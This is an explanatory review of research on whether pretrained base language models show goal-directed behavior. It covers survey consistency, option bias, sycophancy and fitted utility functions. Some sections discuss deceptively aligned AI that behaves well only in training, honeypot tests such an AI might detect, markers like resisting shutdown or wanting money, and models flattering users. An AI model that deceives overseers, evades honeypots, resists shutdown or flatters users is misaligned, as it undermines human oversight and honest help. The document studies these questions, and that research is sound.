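# Empirical Evidence on Goal-Directed Behavior in Pretrained Base Models

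## Base models, later training and what would count as a goal

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers adjust a neural network until it assigns high probability to the token that comes next. Nearly every chat assistant is a base model that developers trained further to answer questions, refuse some of them and carry out tasks. These assistants now work as agents for hours at a time, and people readily describe them as having goals. It is harder to settle whether base models have goals, because most published results on the goals of "language models" come from models that had already gone through this later training.

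Whether a goal comes from pretraining or later training affects what developers can control. If it comes from later training, someone chose the examples or the reward that produced it and could choose differently. A goal learned in pretraining, from trillions of words of text, would be much harder to trace.

### From base model to chat model

At each position in a text, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average penalty. To produce new text, software draws one token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The penalty does not depend on whether the text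 is true or useful, or on what happens in the world after somebody reads it.

Everything after this stage is post-training, and it usually starts with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The penalty stays the same but the text is now a set of example requests with good responses. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model then trains to maximize

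$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term charges the new model $\pi$ for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and raises the probability of the response people preferred relative to the one they rejected. The last of the usual stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check, such as a unit test on a piece of code, decides the reward.

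SFT, like pretraining, penalizes the model token by token for departing from an existing text. Reinforcement learning instead scores the whole response and strengthens whatever led to a high score. This makes it the obvious thing to suspect when a model starts to act as if it had a goal.

Two models' responses to a short prompt show what later training does. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares their continuations of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using human-written demonstrations and RLHF, began an answer with "People went to the moon". Fortune (2022) used the same prompt to show how hard it could be to get GPT-3 to write what a user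 wanted.

GPT-3's continuation is still a good prediction, though. A line like that, alone on a web page, may well come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. The example is also only one prompt, and OpenAI, which was selling the newer model, chose it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider range of responses. Base models may repeat the question, make up further questions, add background to it, or answer it in a form that people don't much like.

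The same researchers compared base and post-trained models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which has been through SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At every position they gave the text so far to the base model, Llama-2-7b, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. That token ranked first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. Shifts were similarly small in two other pairs of the same size, Vicuna against Llama-2 and Mistral-Instruct against Mistral, where the later training was SFT only. Most of the tokens that shifted were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or part of the wording of refusals.

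Lin and colleagues' method does not fully support the conclusion that later training barely changes the model, though they call its effect "superficial". At each position the base model had the chat model's opening words in front of it, so the chat model had already determined the kind of text. The two models differed most over the first few tokens. The share of changed tokens is also a poor guide to goals, since a decision to press a button or leave it alone can depend on one token.

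### What would count as a goal

Behavior is goal-directed when it keeps tending toward the same outcome as circumstances change. For example, a commuter who finds the usual road closed will take another. A falling stone also ends up somewhere predictable, but its behavior isn't goal-directed, because it would stop at a table in its way rather than go around it.

Beyond that, researchers don't agree. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, points out that people define agency differently depending on their purposes, and suggests treating it as several dimensions, each more or less developed in a given system. This approach suits base models, which might do well on one dimension and fail on another. In experiments with language models, researchers have looked for four signs in particular.

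One possible sign of a goal is coherent preferences, meaning choices that don't depend on how the options are worded or ordered and that contain no cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. The absence of cycles is stronger evidence when there are more options. With three options, a model choosing at random would avoid a cycle three times out of four. With ten options and each pair compared once, its chance of avoiding all cycles is about one in ten million. But a model could also avoid cycles by always picking whichever word was more common in its training text, and it would be odd to say that such a model valued common words.

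Instrumental reasoning means choosing something because it helps to reach a further end. The standard example is staying switched on, which helps with almost any task. The main difficulty is showing that a model made a choice for that reason. A model that writes a plea against being shut down may just be continuing a story about a robot. A better test is to vary whether staying on would help with the task and check whether the model's choice changes accordingly.

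A model with a goal should also pursue the same end across contexts. If it favors protecting animals when the prompt is a charity appeal but not when the prompt is a legal memo, any apparent goal comes from the prompt.

The remaining sign is multi-step action, in which each step depends on the result of the last. Base models need help even to begin. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, built a suite of 195 agency tasks to measure how much post-training and better tools improve a model's performance. Its agent built on GPT-4-base had a demonstration of agent behavior in the prompt, while the agents built on two post-trained versions of GPT-4 did not. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of the comparison because it probably came from a different base model, so post-training alone might not explain a difference in scores. Comparing only versions of the same base model is sensible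 but hard, since companies often do not release the base model behind a product.

### The network and the character it writes

All four signs run into the same problem. Text usually has a speaker, or character, and a model that continues the text has to produce that character's words. The character is distinct from the network, so a network that predicts text well can write a schemer's lines without scheming, just as a novelist can write a poisoner's letters convincingly without wanting to harm anyone.

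*One path to coherence*, an essay on idealized predictors, gives the example of an ideal predictor that can continue a text in which somebody gets rich just as well as one in which somebody goes broke. The predictor is coherent in the sense that a utility function describes its behavior, but that function does not rank states of the world, so the predictor is indifferent to who ends up with the money.

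Evan Hubinger's *Agents vs. Predictors* (2023) considers whether an outside observer could distinguish an agent from a predictor when both would write much the same things. Model A is a deceptively aligned agent, which has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Model B predicts what a deceptively aligned agent would do. If both receive convincing proof that most deceptive AIs from similar training end up with some goal X, Model A has little reason to change its goal, but Model B should switch to predicting what an AI with goal X would do, because that is now the better prediction.

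Nobody can run this version as a test because there is no known way to determine a deceptive model's goal. Hubinger suggests a milder test, which gives a model solid information about what most helpful AIs do and measures how much its behavior changes. A real agent that aims to be helpful will also change somewhat, because the conduct of other helpful AIs is evidence about what helps. The test can therefore compare models but cannot classify a single model on its own. It also fails if the model does not believe the information.

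A second difference is how much the outputs vary. Suppose testers set up a honeypot, a fake but realistic chance to misbehave, and 99% of deceptive AIs would recognize it as fake. A deceptive agent is a single draw from that population, so there is a 99% chance that the testers see nothing. The predictor samples from the whole population, so about one in a hundred of its outputs should show the misbehavior, and a tester who draws 300 fresh samples has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

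The easiest test to run, which Hubinger credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, needs only a prompt full of examples of the model acting badly. An agent with a steady aim of acting well should still act well, while a predictor should treat the examples as evidence about whom it is predicting and continue the bad behavior. Good behavior would be stronger evidence for an agent than bad behavior would be for a predictor, because an instruction-tuned model might treat the examples as a sign of what the user wants. Bad behavior therefore does not rule out an agent with the goal of pleasing the user.

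The character can still be harmful. Hubinger thinks the two models are similarly dangerous once they act directly in the world, but that the predictor is easier to deal with because people can test and steer it by changing the evidence it has. *The case for predictive models*, a later post, says that a pure predictor writing the output of a deceptively aligned AI is still "a huge and important problem". Some researchers think even a chat assistant's agency lies largely in the character, a view known as the persona selection model.

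### How much is "I want money" worth?

Hubinger wrote that post as a follow-up to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, his 2023 paper with four co-authors. The paper ends with a list of possible markers of agentic behavior. Most are questions for the model, such as what it would do if humans wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money or wants to be larger, and what goal it would give to another AI it was building. Others are trades offered to the model, such as a promise that many people will get help later if it gives an unhelpful answer now.

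The paper acknowledges that a predictor should also score higher on these markers when it is predicting an agent, so a high score does not show that the network itself is an agent. It proposes giving people the same questions for comparison. A model that scores as much more agentic than humans is probably not just predicting an ordinary human, though it might still be predicting a very driven character. Because the markers measure only behavior, a deceptive model could fake any result, so a low score does not rule out agency.

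One commenter under the paper was skeptical of the whole list, arguing that a model can predict what an agent would say without being an agent in the sense that causes concern. On this view, if a language model were secretly an agent, it would depart from good prediction in ways that systematically steered toward some goal. Merely writing "I want money" is "weaksauce evidence" of agency, especially when a good predictor would have written the same words and they do nothing to move the world toward any goal.

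The reply accepted most of this, agreeing that the markers mostly do not test whether a model is a predictor. But it still called the difference in markers between training regimes "a useful datapoint". It added that if the model is a predictor, the markers measure how agentic the thing it predicts is, which matters in its own right to anyone who wants to avoid predictors that predict malign agents.

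The commenter is right about the limits of a single score, since we would expect a base model trained on text by many people who want money to say that it wants money. But the commenter's standard, a departure from good prediction, is very hard to apply. A researcher would have to know what good prediction would have been, and an invented scenario has no true next token to compare with. A model that gives a word slightly too much probability may be steering toward an outcome or may just have learned that word badly. Researchers could distinguish the two only by finding a pattern across many unrelated prompts, all leaning toward the same outcome.

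Comparing training regimes requires much less. If researchers put the same questions to a base model and to the models developers made from it, any differences in the answers come from the later training or from how the questions had to be presented. The comparison cannot show whether training changed the network's own aims or only the character it tends to write. This limitation matters less for identifying the stage of training at which agent-like behavior appears, because the timing of the change is informative either way.

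### Three confounds

Such comparisons can still go wrong, especially with base models, which are unusually prone to option bias, a tendency to pick an answer for its position or letter rather than its content. Suppose a model picks "A" whatever it stands for. If the researcher always lists the options in the same order, the model seems to have a firm preference. If the researcher swaps the order and tallies each order separately, the preference reverses and the model seems incoherent. Both results come from the option bias. Averaging over both orders removes the false preference, but what remains may be close to chance, as researchers have found when they put survey questions to base models.

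*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by defining goal-directedness relative to capability, as the degree to which a model uses the abilities it has toward a given goal. They applied the measure to leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Base models pose an additional problem because they may not treat the prompt as a task at all. GPT-3, for example, probably knew enough about the moon landing to tell a six-year-old something about it, but it may not have treated a prompt asking for this as a request.

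Instruction contamination works in the opposite direction, making a base model look more like its post-trained versions and so hiding part of what post-training does. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many transcripts of people talking to chatbots have appeared on the web, and developers sometimes add instruction data to the pretraining text on purpose. A recent base model may therefore have learned to write as an assistant, or as an agent with tools, before any post-training began. Researchers who prompt base models to follow instructions have to account for this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* asked that its questions be given only to models that had never trained on such questions outside pretraining, but that condition does not help when the pretraining text itself contains the questions along with a chatbot's answers. Older base models such as GPT-3 have less of this contamination,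 but they are also weaker, which brings back the capability problem.

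## Survey answers before and after fine-tuning

Coherent preferences are the easiest of the four signs to look for, because a researcher can ask a model a question, reword it and see whether the answer holds. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) did this with base models and the chat models made from them, and found the base models more consistent. A base model with no view at all could earn the same score, and other work on how base models answer multiple-choice questions makes indifference a likelier explanation than settled values from pretraining that later training disturbs.

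### How the study measured consistency

The question set has about 8,000 questions, including rewordings and translations, on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions and sorted the topics into controversial ones, such as abortion and gun control, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving and national parks. The topics came from the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Most are yes-or-no questions, and each answer counts as support for or opposition to the topic. For example, "yes" counts as support for euthanasia if the question is whether to legalize it, but as opposition if the question is whether to worry that people could misuse such a law.

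Moore and colleagues tested models for four kinds of consistency. A model is consistent over paraphrases if it gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and over a topic if it takes the same side on several questions about, say, euthanasia. They also compared answers to the same question in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Finally, they asked models to write arguments about a question and checked whether the arguments favored the same side as the multiple-choice answer.

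The comparison of base and post-trained models mainly uses three model families, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) each and Yi with 34 billion. It covers paraphrases and topics, using multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and a few other models were tested only in their post-trained versions, so their results provide no evidence about pretraining.

For each question the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option letter. A model that put 0.7 on the letter for "yes" and 0.3 on the letter for "no" therefore counted as 70/30, and not simply as a yes. To compare two such splits, $P$ and $P'$, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

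$$D_{JS}(P\,\|\,P') = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P').$$

$M$ is the average of the two splits, and $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$ measures how far $P$ is from $M$, summing over the possible answers $c$. The divergence is 0 for two identical splits and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 bit for a complete flip from certain support to certain opposition. For a set of several questions, the researchers found the split closest on average to all the others and averaged the divergences from that split. On the scale they report, 0 means identical answers throughout, and the worst possible score on questions with two answers is about 0.46.

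The scores for topic consistency on US questions in English were:

| Respondent | Mean inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | .12 | .07 | .20 |
| Llama 3 chat | .19 | 0 | .45 |
| People (84 participants) | .29 | 0 | .44 |

The chat model was about 60% more inconsistent than its base model. Chat models in the other families were also more inconsistent than their base models on both topics and paraphrases, except for Llama 3, whose base model was not more consistent on paraphrases.

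The spread across topics differed even more than the means. Llama 3 chat scored about .4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about .2 and .1. People, like the chat model, were very consistent on some topics and very inconsistent on others, whereas the base model was moderately consistent on all of them.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate human inconsistency. Participants had to answer yes or no, so a person who moved from barely yes to barely no was scored as reversing completely, while a model that made the same move was scored as hardly changing. When they rescored everyone using only each respondent's top answer, the gap between people and models shrank, which suggests that some of the models' apparent consistency came from being allowed to hedge between answers.

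### Values or indifference?

Suppose a model splits 55/45 in favor of euthanasia on one question and 45/55 on the next. Its top answer has flipped. The average of the two splits is 50/50, and the distance of each from that average is

$$0.55\log_2\frac{0.55}{0.5} + 0.45\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.5} \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}.$$

If another model goes from 95/5 to 5/95, its top answer also flips, but the divergence is about 0.71 bits, a hundred times larger. The first model looks extremely consistent only because its answers stayed close to 50/50. A model that split exactly 50/50 on every question would get a perfect consistency score on every topic without having any values.

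The divergence is a suitable measure of whether a model's probabilities are stable, since it counts a small change as small. But low inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has values, because values also require a preference for some answers over others. Researchers who fit utility functions to pairwise choices need to check for such a preference too.

The published scores have a ceiling of .46, which matches a version of the measure that uses natural logarithms rather than bits and takes a square root at the end. On that scale, a flip from 55/45 to 45/55 scores about .035, and a flip from 95/5 to 5/95 scores about .38. A flip from 67/33 to 33/67 scores about .12, which is the mean for Llama 3 base. But a move from 97/3 to 75/25 also scores about .12, even though only the model's confidence changes. The same score therefore fits both a model that consistently favors one side and a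 model that drifts across the midpoint from one question to the next.

The base model's consistency varied little from topic to topic, which suggests that the content of the questions affected its answers less than it affected those of the people and the chat model. A respondent who reads the questions and has opinions about them should be more consistent on some topics than others, as the people and the chat model were, because the questions on some topics are more closely related. The women's rights questions ask about equal pay, protection from discrimination at work, sexual harassment and reproductive decisions, and someone who favors women's rights would probably say yes to all four. The euthanasia questions ask both whether it should be legal and whether it could be misused or lead to involuntary killing. A thoughtful person may want euthanasia to be legal and still worry about misuse,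 but the scoring counts that position as inconsistent.

A base model's hedging may be good prediction on topics that divide people. The prompt doesn't reveal who is answering, and Americans disagree about euthanasia, so a model that has learned to predict text should split its probability between the possible speakers. This explains hedging less well on equal pay, where a good predictor should expect most people to agree. Llama 3 base was somewhat steadier on women's rights than on euthanasia, which could reflect some knowledge of how much people agree on each topic, but its inconsistency never came close to zero, the level its chat version reached.

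The chat model's pattern may also reflect a tendency to answer "yes", which the models in the study showed. A model that always said yes would have an inconsistency score of 0 on women's rights, because yes counts as support on all four questions. It would score about .45 on euthanasia, where yes counts as support on three questions and opposition on two. Llama 3 chat's results were close to this pattern. Moore and colleagues checked for this tendency by keeping only questions where yes means support. A model that always said yes would show no inconsistency on those questions, but overall consistency hardly changed. Yes-saying is therefore not the main cause of the overall results, though it may have contributed on particular topics.

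The consistency scores cannot be used to distinguish values from indifference. The option probabilities used to compute them could be, if a researcher reported how far each answer is from 50/50 and how often the model favors the same side when the wording changes. The study reports average support for each topic, but an average near the middle could come from answers near 50/50 on every question or from firm answers on opposite sides that cancel out.

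Moore and colleagues claim less than a reader might infer from the main comparison. They call consistency a necessary but not sufficient condition, and they don't address whether models are agents with beliefs. They also could not explain why post-training made the models' consistency uneven, because the companies had not released their post-training data.

Another reason for caution is that the base models needed help with the answer format. The researchers added an example to the prompt, asking whether this was a question, with "yes" as the chosen answer. This was sensible, but the example could account for part of what looks like a trait of the base model.

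### The pull of the first option

A model's clear lean toward one option does not show that it favors that answer, because it may favor the option's letter or position instead. Moore and colleagues randomized the order of the answers to guard against this bias. They found order bias mainly in models below 34 billion parameters, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and not in the larger models used for their main results.

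The study shuffled the answer options, so a model that strongly favored whichever came first would have looked very inconsistent. The large base models' low inconsistency scores are evidence against a bias that strong, but a mild bias is harder to rule out. A model that put 67% on the first option, regardless of its content, would swing between 67/33 and 33/67 as the order changed and would score about .12 on a pair of questions with opposite orders. A model with no opinions could therefore have matched Llama 3 base's mean score, though nothing in the study shows that Llama 3 base behaved this way.

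The best direct measurement of option bias is in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023). They asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The base models included GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The post-trained models included Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct and GPT-4.

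The survey asks about facts such as sex, health insurance and income, so it does not test values. Its advantage is that the true distribution of answers is known from about 3.2 million people. If a base model treated the prompt as a questionnaire filled in by a random American, its probabilities should roughly match the census. For instance, it should give each sex about half the probability, and put most of the probability on "no" when asked whether the person gave birth in the past year.

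For each model, the researchers computed the entropy of its answers, a measure of spread scaled so that 1 means equal probability on every option and 0 means all of it on one. The entropy of census answers varies widely from question to question, but that of the base models' answers hardly varied. It depended instead on the model's size, with larger models spreading their probability more evenly across the options.

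To see why, the researchers asked each question with the options in many different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They defined A-bias as

$$P(\text{the model picks "A"}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of options. A model that cared only about content would score 0, since each answer would take its turn at "A". Every model they tested had a substantial A-bias. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the worst of it and often put nearly everything on one letter. By simply reversing the two answers to the question about sex, a researcher could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

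Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders, so that no answer benefited from its position. For base models of all sizes, the result was close to a uniform distribution on every question. The post-trained models were still closer to uniform than to the census, but their answers varied much more from one question to another. GPT-4's answers came closest to the human data, but they were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Post-training had made the content of the question matter more, but it had not removed the A-bias, which was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

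Two different behaviors can produce a uniform average. A small model that always picks "A" produces one because each answer is listed first equally often, while a large model can produce one by spreading its probability evenly before any averaging. Moore and colleagues' base models fit the large-model case rather well, since neither the letter nor the content influenced their answers much, and the splits were therefore similar in every comparison the researchers made. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the match is only suggestive.

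Base models' near-uniform answers also explain an odd earlier finding about whose opinions they share. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans, and found base models closest to people who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, in those polls, these groups' answers are the closest to uniform within their categories of income, ideology and religion, so random answers would also match them best. The resemblance therefore need not come from who wrote the training text.

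These results don't prove that base models lack preferences. Large base models have surely learned enough about Americans to do better than uniform guessing on whether someone gave birth last year. Their failure to do so suggests that the multiple-choice format is the problem, and the format could also hide whatever they may have learned about values.

### Three base models that chose the first answer

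In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) began with the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They gave each model opinion questions from Pew surveys with numbered options and recorded the number with the highest score. In every question set, each model chose the first-listed option on at least 94.9% of questions, and in most sets the figure was 100%.

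Liu and colleagues did not treat these answers as value preferences, because nobody had trained the base models to answer in that format, and they left those models out of their analysis of values. They were right to do so. They had picked questions on which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, fell on opposite sides of the scale, so a model that always picks option 1 would agree with whichever group's answer came first. Any political leaning they measured in the base models would have reflected the order of the answer options in the Pew questionnaire.

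These models are much smaller than the ones behind Moore and colleagues' main results, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Among the small models in the earlier study, only the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters showed no order bias, whereas the base Llama-3.1-8B almost always chose the first option. Post-training may explain the difference, but so could the change in model version or prompt.

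The rest of the experiment shows how quickly post-training can supply what the survey did not detect. For the party questions, Liu and colleagues rewrote 100 questions in 25 ways each and attached answers in eleven mixtures, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They then ran SFT on the same base model separately with each mixture, using 2,500 short examples each time. When the eleven resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered the original questions, the share of their matching answers that were Democratic ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

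Training also tended to push answers further from an even balance than the training mixture itself was. Across the post-training methods, this gap was about 12 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on questions whose meaning the training had covered. On questions it had not covered, the answers shifted in the same direction but by less than the mixture would imply. So the models had learned something more general than a list of answers, but it carried over only partly to new questions.

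Some of these leanings persisted when the researchers told models to disregard their earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Among models that were neutral after each of two training stages, 58% of the answers that had matched the group they leaned toward flipped to the other side. The figure was 2% for models that leaned Republican after both stages and 14% for those that leaned Democratic. This resistance is closer to a steady preference than anything the base models produced, but it is a preference about which number to print after a survey question. The experiment doesn't test whether it would affect anything else the models do.

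The training method affected whether further training could remove a slant. A second round of SFT on a balanced mixture could return a slanted model to neutral, but DPO on the same mixture left most of the slant in place. Some models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and rewards the better ones, did not return to neutral under any mixture the researchers tried. A slant introduced by a choice at one stage of training can therefore persist through several later stages and affect a chat model's final answers.

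### Do base models flatter the user?

Opinions about euthanasia or taxes ought to stay the same whoever is asking, but a flatterer changes the answer to agree with each listener. Adjusting answers to secure agreement looks more like pursuing a goal than giving a fixed opinion does, and a report of flattery in base models caused a good deal of surprise.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test in which a person introduces herself as a language technology researcher, says whether she thinks her field is on the right track, and asks an assistant for its opinion. The model then chooses whether to agree or disagree with a claim about the field. Larger models sided with the user far more often than smaller ones. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the effect was already present at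 zero steps, before any preference training.

This is strange behavior for a predictor. Nothing in the prompt shows that the assistant shares the user's opinion, so a well-calibrated prediction of the assistant's answer should be uncertain. Perez and colleagues suggested that the web contains many conversations between people with similar views, which would make agreement more likely. That may justify some lean toward agreement, but hardly near-certainty.

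A rerun of the test on OpenAI's models in 2023 gave a very different picture. Agreement was 53.7% for davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, and 53.5% for davinci-002, a newer base model, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. Agreement did not rise with size among the base models. Another researcher reported 56.7% for GPT-4-Base on 1,000 questions. An earlier and rougher run, with 200 to 400 questions per model, had already shown where the strong flattery was:

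| OpenAI model | Later training | Average probability on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| curie | none | 48% |
| davinci | none | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | none | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT variant | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT variant | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning | 93% |

These figures are for the questions about language research. Both models above 90% had been post-trained, but only one with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was clearly not necessary to reach that level. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with the same variant of SFT, yet they differ by 35 points, which suggests that the data probably mattered more than the method.

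People who discussed the results tried several explanations for why the two companies' base models behaved so differently, beginning with simple ones such as a difference in scoring. The rerun gave much the same results, however, when it used Anthropic's scoring method. With that method, Perez and colleagues had counted the share of questions on which the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while the rerun had averaged the probabilities. A model that leaned 55/45 toward the user on every question would score 100% by the first method and 55% by the second.

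The prompts also differed slightly, because Anthropic's ended with the assistant starting to state which answer it believed was best. Adding those words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, changes too small to matter.

One suggestion was that Anthropic's "base" model was not really a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had prepared models for RLHF with context distillation. Researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations featuring a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, then trained it to respond without them as it had with them. This training teaches a model to play an assistant. If Perez and colleagues counted RLHF steps from that point, their "zero steps" model had already had a first round of post-training, and its tendency to agree with users would be much less surprising.

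The paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained language models, and when someone asked Perez about this, he replied that the paper had used no context distillation. Context distillation would have been a good explanation for the results, but without evidence to the contrary, his answer should settle the question.

That leaves a real difference between base models, and pretraining data is the most obvious possible cause. Anthropic's result is harder to dismiss as a fluke because Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on PaLM in 2023 and found substantial flattery in the larger base versions, and more after instruction tuning. ChatGPT transcripts on the web can't explain Anthropic's result, because Anthropic trained its models before those transcripts existed. For a base model trained today, instruction data in the pretraining set would be the first explanation to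 rule out.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. If the agreeing answer is "A" as often as "B", a model that always chose "A" would agree with the user half the time. A score near 50% could therefore reflect independence, uncertainty about what the assistant thinks, or the same bias toward one letter that distorted the surveys. None of these can explain the tuned models' scores above 90%, since a model can only score that high by taking account of what the user said.

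## Pairwise choices and fitted utility functions

In a stricter test of coherent preferences, researchers have a model choose between two outcomes for thousands of pairs, then check whether the choices fit a single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that value systems have already emerged in large language models. But all the models they list are post-trained, so the results can't show whether the preferences were already present after pretraining. Other researchers have since compared models built on the same base, checkpoints of one model, and the word probabilities of base models, with mixed results.

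### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each prompt showed two of them, labeled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The researchers gave the model each prompt ten times, then swapped the options and asked ten more times. A model that picked the fall in poverty over the kayak in 18 of 20 answers would have a preference of 0.9 for it. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about. It favored outcomes with few comparisons so far and pairs that looked evenly matched.

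When each question is asked with the options in both orders, a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so its bias is scored as a tie. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such answers express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and always took the car when it fell to $1,000. This is good evidence that the interpretation holds for GPT-4o, but applying it to base models is riskier. The three small base models that nearly always chose the first option on Pew questions may have failed to handle the format.

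The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw and not as a fixed number. The utility of outcome $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$ be the gap between the means and $s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$ the combined spread. The probability of choosing $x$ is then

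$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose both variances are 1 and the means are 1 apart. Then $s = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and $\Phi(1/1.41) \approx 0.76$, so the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 76% of the time. The figure is 92% with a gap of 2 and 50% with no gap. The fitted means and variances are those that best reproduce the observed choices. If they also predict choices left out of the fit, a single noisy ranking describes the model's behavior well.

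As a separate check, Mazeika and colleagues took outcomes three at a time and computed the probability that a model's choices formed a cycle. Random choices form a cycle 25% of the time, and even a model that follows one ranking 90% of the time on each pair forms one 9% of the time. A very low rate therefore requires preferences that are firm as well as consistent. An indifferent model does badly on this test, although it could get a perfect score on the survey measure of consistency.

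### What rises with scale, and in which models

The main results cover 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, ordered by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. The preference rankings produced by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the prompts, added typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels.

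A further experiment tested for instrumental structure, meaning that a model values some states for what they lead to. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two end states. Suppose hard work brings a 70% chance of promotion and coasting brings 20%, and a promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0. A model that values hard work and coasting only for the chance of promotion should give them utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so not just any set of probabilities would fit. But a model might also rate hard work highly because it had learned that people praise it, without working out what it leads to.

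The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, so the ranking from their forced choices carried over to free text, though far from perfectly.

Some of this coherence may be easy to achieve. Nearly everyone would rank the asteroid below the kayak, and a model that has learned what people approve of could rank many of the 500 outcomes without having preferences of its own. Choices between outcomes of similar value are a harder test.

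The 33 models used in most of the experiments, listed in an appendix, are all chat or instruction-tuned versions, ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and GPT-4o. The rise with scale was therefore observed among post-trained models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause. Similar post-training would explain this just as well, since companies train their assistants toward much the same idea of a helpful and harmless character. Testing the base versions of the same models would have helped to separate the two explanations.

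Another experiment shows that post-training can at least rewrite such a ranking. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on about 10,000 choices whose answers came from a simulated assembly of American citizens. On questions left out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### How much depends on the question

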